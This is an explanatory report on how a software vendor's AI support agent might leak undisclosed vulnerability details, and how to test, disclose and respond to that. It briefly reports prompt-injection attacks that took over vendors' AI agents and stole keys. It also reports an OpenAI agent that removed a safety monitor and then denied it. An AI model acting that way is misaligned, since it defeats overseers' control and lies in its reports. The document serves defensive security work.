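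Testers also need to check for leaks outside the replies. Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in a private document and tested a common way of combining a small model on the user's device with a larger one in the cloud. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five of 48 sessions the whole code reached the cloud server in drafts that the user never saw. At Larkfield, similar leaks could occur in tool calls, web addresses and any logs that an outside company can read.

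Searching replies for the decoys' exact details misses paraphrases and hints. A more thorough test uses two copies of the tracker that are identical except that only one contains the decoys. Testers put the same questions to an agent connected to each copy, many times, because a model's wording varies. Someone who sees only the replies and their timing then guesses which copy contains the decoys. If the guesses are right clearly more than half the time, secrets are affecting what customers see. This is a practical test of the kind of property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda.

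Larkfield's leak rate depends on how it counts leaks. Shim and colleagues measure both the share of sensitive items that leak and the share of conversations in which at least one leaks. If 100 conversations each put five decoys at risk, and one decoy leaks in each of five conversations, the first measure is 1 percent and the second is 5 percent. The second is more relevant to Larkfield because one disclosed flaw can be enough for an attack.

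A test without leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero, just as 6,000 failed attacks on the email assistant didn't rule out a success rate of one in 2,000. Repeating the same questions adds less evidence than asking new ones. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, all 141 attacked runs were safe, but they covered only 47 different combinations of task and attack, so the researchers conclude only that the true resistance rate is probably at least 92.4 percent.

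An agent that refuses every question would pass all these tests, so Larkfield also has to measure lost usefulness. It can run a month of real support questions with and without the protections and compare how many the agent answers correctly and how many it hands to an employee. The questions should include some about harmless problems that resemble secret ones, such as a sheet name that is cut off in a page heading, because a cautious filter is most likely to block those. People should check a sample of the scores. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues found that all three were misjudged.

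The tests should continue after launch, since an update can break a protection. Larkfield could have a program query the agent about the decoys every hour and alert the security team if one leaks. It would need a decoy everywhere the agent can search. In the Copilot failure, a decoy email in the inbox would not have leaked, even though Copilot was summarising confidential messages from Sent Items.

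## What may customers be told, and how should the agent say it?

Even if Larkfield's agent can't read any secret tickets, customers will ask it whether a crash is dangerous and whether they should stop using the converter. The company has to decide what an honest answer may include when no fix is available yet.

### Who may know before the fix

Two international standards cover a vendor's part in disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the company's engineers confirm and repair the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors work together, publishes a guide to coordinated disclosure that describes each party's role. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect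 several vendors.

The common principle is that details go first to the people who can help repair the flaw. The table applies this principle to Larkfield's sheet-name flaw.

| Who | What they may know before version 6.5 is released |
|---|---|
| The researcher who reported the flaw | Everything they found, and progress on the fix |
| The security team and the engineers writing the fix | Everything |
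| Other vendors whose products have the same flaw | What they need to write and test their own fixes |
| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | What it needs to find those vendors and agree on a date |
| Support staff | Wording that the security team has approved |
| Customers | Normally nothing about this flaw, unless attackers are already using it |

Larkfield should treat a customer-facing agent like a member of its support staff. It wouldn't give a new support worker unrestricted access to its security tickets and rely on their discretion.

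Vendors' policies are often stricter than customers expect. Apple "doesn't disclose, discuss, or confirm security issues" until it has investigated them and a patch is available, which rules out telling a customer that she has guessed correctly. Oracle gives no customer advance notice and says it treats them alike "in order to protect all customers equally". A vendor that warned one customer early would be favouring her over the rest, and it couldn't be sure over chat that she wasn't an attacker with an account.

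### When the secret belongs to other vendors too

Suppose the sheet-name flaw is in an open-source library that Larkfield and 12 other vendors use to read spreadsheets, rather than in Larkfield's own code. All 13 agree to an embargo, under which they keep the details private and publish their fixes on the same day. If Larkfield's agent explains the trigger to an outsider in the second week of the embargo, that person can attack the customers of all 13 vendors. Larkfield might rush out its own fix, but some of the other vendors may not have one yet.

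Each added member makes an embargo more likely to leak. If each of the 13 vendors had a 3 percent chance of leaking, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 percent (1 − 0.97¹³).

A vendor that endangers an embargo can also lose early notice of later flaws. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found the KRACK flaws, which affected almost every Wi-Fi device. He let the OpenBSD operating system project release its fix early and without explanation. He later called this a mistake, because others could have discovered the flaws by studying the fix, and said that OpenBSD would learn of future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

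Larkfield should therefore keep tickets about embargoed flaws where no customer-facing agent can search them, even if it accepts some risk with its own secrets, because the other 12 vendors never agreed to that risk.

### Does secrecy protect customers?

The case against secrecy is that customers run the vulnerable software and bear the damage. If they knew about the flaw, they could switch off the affected feature or stop accepting workbooks from strangers. They may already be in danger, because the vendor can't be sure it found the flaw first.

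Secrecy also reduces the pressure on vendors to fix flaws. Google left Chromium's Background Fetch flaw without a complete fix for about 41 months, but one reportedly arrived within 13 days of the accidental exposure. Google's engineers may have been close to finishing anyway, but the publicity probably made a difference.

Attackers often exploit a published flaw within days, while many customers take months to install a fix. Before a fix exists, the only protection is a mitigation, a change that reduces the danger without repairing the flaw. A precise mitigation, such as a limit on the length of sheet names, can reveal what triggers the flaw.

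Which side is right depends on how many customers would act on a warning and how much the warning would increase attacks. Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 customers. If warned, 400 would apply a mitigation that fully protects them, and the other 600 would remain exposed. The attack rates below are invented.

| | Customers attacked if Larkfield stays silent | Customers attacked if it publishes the mitigation |
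|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside knows the flaw | 1,000 × 1% = 10 | 600 × 3% = 18 |
| The agent has leaked the details | 1,000 × 5% = 50 | 600 × 6% = 36 |

Silence is better before a leak, because publication triples the danger to customers who ignore the warning. After a leak, attackers may already have the details, so publishing adds little danger and is the better choice. If 80 percent of customers would apply the mitigation, publishing would be better in both cases. A vendor therefore has less reason to keep a vulnerability secret if its customers act quickly on warnings.

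Researchers have found ways to limit secrecy without publishing everything. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, whether or not there is a fix. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Like DIVD's list of open cases, these announcements let customers know to expect a fix while giving attackers very little information.

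Larkfield's agent can also give advice that is sound whether or not a secret flaw exists. It can tell every customer to run the converter under an account with few permissions, keep it away from important data and accept workbooks only from people they trust. This would limit the damage from the sheet-name flaw without revealing it. Such general advice is less effective than a specific warning and easier to ignore.

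### The Cyber Resilience Act

European Union law has settled part of this dispute. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report certain security events since 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

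The law would cover Larkfield if it sold its converter in the EU, since customers install the program and connect it to a network. The law probably wouldn't cover Larkfield's support chat, because it excludes remote software that users only access, unless that software supports the functions of a covered product.

Two events trigger a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without permission. The other is a severe incident, which Addleshaw Goddard describes as one that harms the product's ability to protect data or puts malicious code into the product or its users' systems. An unexploited flaw doesn't have to be reported, however serious, so all 200 of Larkfield's secret tickets could lawfully stay secret for now.

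The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an official summary of the reporting rules, gives these deadlines:

| When | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | A full notification |
| Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| Within a month of the full notification | A final report on a severe incident |

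The early warning can be short. It has to state that the manufacturer is dealing with a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available.

These reports go to authorities, not to the public. The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but can delay this on security grounds in exceptional cases. The full notification covers only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a copy of the law with its definitions inserted, the manufacturer must also indicate how sensitive it considers the information.

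Once a manufacturer is aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must also inform the affected users, and "where appropriate all users". Where necessary, it must tell them how to protect themselves. Addleshaw Goddard reads this as a duty to inform people according to their risk, not to publish the details to everyone. But in these cases a manufacturer can no longer wait for a fix before telling affected customers anything.

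When the company sends one of these notices, it should add the approved text to the agent's list of known issues at the same time. If Larkfield emailed its customers about an attack in the morning and the agent was still saying in the afternoon that it couldn't discuss security, some of them would reasonably doubt the email.

### Does a leak by the agent have to be reported?

A leaked ticket isn't evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw, so it doesn't make the flaw an actively exploited vulnerability. It is less clear whether the leak is a severe incident. The leak doesn't change the converter or put malicious code on anyone's server, but Article 14 of the law also counts incidents that are *capable* of such effects. A lawyer could argue that giving a stranger a working demonstration file qualifies. The argument is weaker if the agent revealed only a release date.

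The Commission's July 2026 guidance isn't binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it. Manufacturers may also report voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard recommends considering this when it is unclear how to classify an event. Larkfield would be sensible to report a leaked exploit voluntarily. Breaking the reporting rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

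The law matters more for what customers tell the agent. The deadlines start once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened, and a customer's complaint can prompt that assessment as easily as an expert's report. Suppose a customer writes on Friday evening that her server began sending data to an unknown address after it converted a stranger's workbook. If the agent files this as an ordinary crash, the security team may not see it until Monday. Larkfield could argue that it wasn't yet aware, but it would have to explain to an authority why its own support system took a weekend to pass on the warning.

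A leak might also be a personal data breach under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the ticket named the researcher or a customer. The GDPR has its own 72-hour reporting deadline.

### Denial, refusal and a standard answer

If a customer asks about a vulnerability that the company hasn't disclosed, the agent can deny that it exists, refuse to discuss it, or give the same standard answer it gives about harmless bugs.

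If the agent denies every vulnerability that customers ask about, its denials don't reveal which ones are real. But a customer who is told that her crash is harmless may go on converting workbooks from strangers, and when the advisory appears five weeks later, she will have the false statement in writing. The agent can't lie only to attackers, because it can't distinguish her from an attacker with an invented crash report.

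Refusing to answer is honest, but it reveals the secret if the agent refuses only when it has one to keep. Suppose a customer asks, in two short conversations, whether a bug is a security problem. The first bug is harmless and cuts off sheet names in page headings. The second is the long-sheet-name crash.

| The customer asks about | If the agent refuses only for secrets | If the agent gives a standard answer |
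|---|---|---|
| Cut-off page headings | "No, that only affects the display." | "We don't discuss whether a bug affects security until we've published an advisory." |
| The long-sheet-name crash | "I can't discuss that." | "We don't discuss whether a bug affects security until we've published an advisory." |

Both replies in the middle column are true and neither contains a word from a ticket, but anyone who compares them learns which bug to study. The right-hand column prevents this because it has no differing replies to compare.

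A little arithmetic shows how strong the signal can be. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a given crash involves a secret flaw. The agent refuses 90 percent of questions about secret flaws and, by mistake, 1 percent of questions about harmless bugs. After a refusal, the chance that the flaw is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48 percent.

One polite refusal has raised the attacker's estimate of the probability of a recorded vulnerability from 1 percent to almost 50 percent. If the agent gives the same answer whether or not a vulnerability is recorded, the estimate stays at 1 percent.

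Under the rule for Larkfield, a reply may depend on the customer's question and on public information, but not on whether a secret ticket exists. The list of known issues needs the same care. If most entries end with "This bug does not affect security", an entry without that sentence stands out as much as a refusal would.

The standard answer fails to reassure the customer with the cut-off headings, although Larkfield could safely reassure her if hers were the only question anyone ever asked.

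A good standard answer does more than refuse. For the customer with the crashing workbook, it could read: "This crash isn't on our list of known issues. The list doesn't include security problems we haven't announced, and I can't see those. I've sent your workbook to our engineers. In the meantime, please convert workbooks only from people you trust." If the agent searches only the separate list, all of this is true whether or not a secret ticket about her crash exists.

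That agent could also truthfully say "I'm not aware of any security problem," but this answer is worse because many customers would take it to mean that the company knows of none.

### What the model makers say about lying

Larkfield's instructions supplement the behaviour that the developer has already tried to train into the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing that behaviour, and the documents differ on whether a model may lie to keep a secret.

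OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 version of the company's Model Spec, whose five main values include honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and considered them similar in philosophy and practice.

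OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, has detailed rules about secrets, which are a reasonable though not certain guide to the current ones. They cover private material that a company gives the model through files or connectors, which would include tickets. The model must not reveal such material in any form that would let someone reconstruct it, including a paraphrase. If a user probes for it, the model should refuse without confirming or denying anything.

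OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. The model gives a good answer.
2. It refuses to answer.
3. It misleads the user by leaving something out.
4. It states something false.
5. It reveals the confidential information.

OpenAI therefore allows the model to lie only as a last resort, when a refusal would reveal the secret. Its example is a model with a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model can safely refuse, because it would refuse the same question about any word. But if the user asks whether it recognises the phrase "Never use the word", a refusal confirms the guess, because the model would have answered normally if the phrase had been wrong. OpenAI wants the model to reply as if it had never seen the phrase.

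OpenAI is concerned that someone could reconstruct a secret by guessing one word at a time and treating each refusal as a "yes". If each word of a ten-word sentence could be any of 1,000 words, guessing the entire sentence at once could take up to 10³⁰ attempts, while guessing word by word would take at most 10,000.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter. Claude may decline to share information, including for a company's legitimate business reasons, but it should basically never lie to anyone or create a false impression, even through technically true statements. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

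The difference is clearest when a company wants to hide which model its product uses. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a company has told its bot to deflect questions about this. The bot may reply that it isn't sure, although OpenAI warns that misleading people can violate its usage policies. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to answer but shouldn't deny being Claude.

Anthropic's rule suits a support agent better than OpenAI's, which OpenAI compares to the way an honest employee would protect confidential information. A lie told only to a cheat may do little harm, but a support agent would tell the same lie to honest customers, who rely partly on its answers to decide what to run on their servers.

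Larkfield can also avoid the situation OpenAI worries about, in which an assistant has to choose between lying and revealing what it is hiding. A general assistant gets many innocent questions of the form "Do you recognise this phrase?" and can't refuse them all, but a support agent for a spreadsheet converter can give the same answer to every question about undisclosed flaws.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Larkfield should write its standard answer into the software where it can, and test the model's behaviour in all other cases.

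### When the agent should fetch a person

The agent also needs rules for handing a conversation to the security team. It should decide whether to do so based only on what the customer says, so that the handover doesn't reveal a match with a secret ticket.

| What the customer describes | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A crash that isn't on the list | Collects the workbook and sends it to the engineers |
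| A worry that a bug may be a security problem | Gives the standard answer and offers the security team's address |
| A way to make the server run their own code | Takes the report through a restricted form and gives a reference number |
| Signs of a real attack | Alerts the security engineer on duty and advises the customer to disconnect the server |

The third row covers new vulnerability reports, which need more care than ordinary support requests. The form should create a ticket that only the security team can read, because an ordinary support ticket might be visible to every employee and to another AI tool. The agent shouldn't ask the customer to paste attack code into the chat if there is a safer way to send it, and it shouldn't promise a reward or a date for the fix.

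The agent also shouldn't check whether Larkfield already has the same report. Even a polite reply like "Thanks, we know about this one" confirms a secret flaw to someone who may only have been guessing. A member of the security team can tell a genuine researcher later that the report is a duplicate, after examining the evidence and agreeing on how both sides will handle the details. Coordinated disclosure depends on that conversation, and an agent can't have it with a stranger in a chat window.

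Some customers will report an attack in vague terms, such as "the server has been acting strangely since yesterday". The agent should lean towards alerting someone, because a false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to check, while a missed report could use up the 24 hours that the CRA allows.

### After a leak

If the precautions fail and the agent tells a customer that a sheet name of more than 1,000 characters overruns the converter's memory, Larkfield can still affect what happens next.

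1. **Stop the leak and preserve the logs.** Larkfield disconnects the agent from wherever the text came from. It saves the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and its settings, and restricts access to this record because it now contains the secret. The agent's own account is no substitute. Constantin mentions that OpenAI had recently disclosed a case in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.
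2. **Look for other recipients.** The same ticket may have shaped replies to other customers. Engineers can search the logs for every conversation in which it was part of the model's input.
3. **Treat the flaw as public.** Larkfield can ask the customer to keep the details to herself, and she probably will. It can't check whether she has already posted them on a forum, so it should plan as if attackers had them.
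4. **Tell the embargo partners and the researcher the same day.** They need to know what leaked, when, and to how many people. The other vendors may want to release their fixes early, and the researcher may no longer see a reason to stay silent.
5. **Speed up the fix.** A complete repair may need five weeks of testing, but a small update that rejects any workbook with an overlong sheet name might be ready in days.
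6. **Publish a mitigation.** The reason for withholding precise advice has largely gone. Every customer should receive it at the same time, and the agent should have the approved wording too.
7. **Watch for attacks.** Engineers now know exactly what to look for in customers' crash reports. Reliable evidence of exploitation would start the CRA's deadlines.

The only order that matters is that Larkfield warns the other 12 vendors before it publishes its mitigation. Publishing first would reveal to everyone a vulnerability that had leaked to one person, while the other vendors' customers had no protection.

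How much of this Larkfield should do depends on what the agent revealed and how severe the flaw is. If the agent revealed only that a security release was due in five weeks, an emergency update would be an overreaction, because a rushed fix can break customers' systems or fail to fix the flaw. If the flaw lets someone take over a server and Larkfield can't tell whether the recipient was an attacker, it should assume they were.

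The leak has also exposed a flaw in the agent itself, and AI vendors don't have a good record of disclosing such flaws. The researcher Aonan Guan used planted instructions to take over AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and stole access keys from each. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three paid him bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added to the security notes in its documentation. GitHub at first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500.

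This is partly excusable, because a prompt injection often exploits the way a model reads text, which no single patch can repair, and The Next Web notes that no established framework exists for disclosing such flaws. But some customers were still running older versions of these tools. Without an advisory they had no reason to update, and without a CVE number their security scanners could not flag the flaws. Keeping a flaw secret protects customers only until a fix lets them defend themselves.

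If Larkfield built its agent and runs it on its own servers, customers have nothing to update, and a direct message to those affected may be enough. If it bought the agent, other companies may be leaking their secret tickets through the same fault. Larkfield should report the fault to the seller privately, as the researcher did with the sheet-name flaw, and press for a public advisory once there is a fix.
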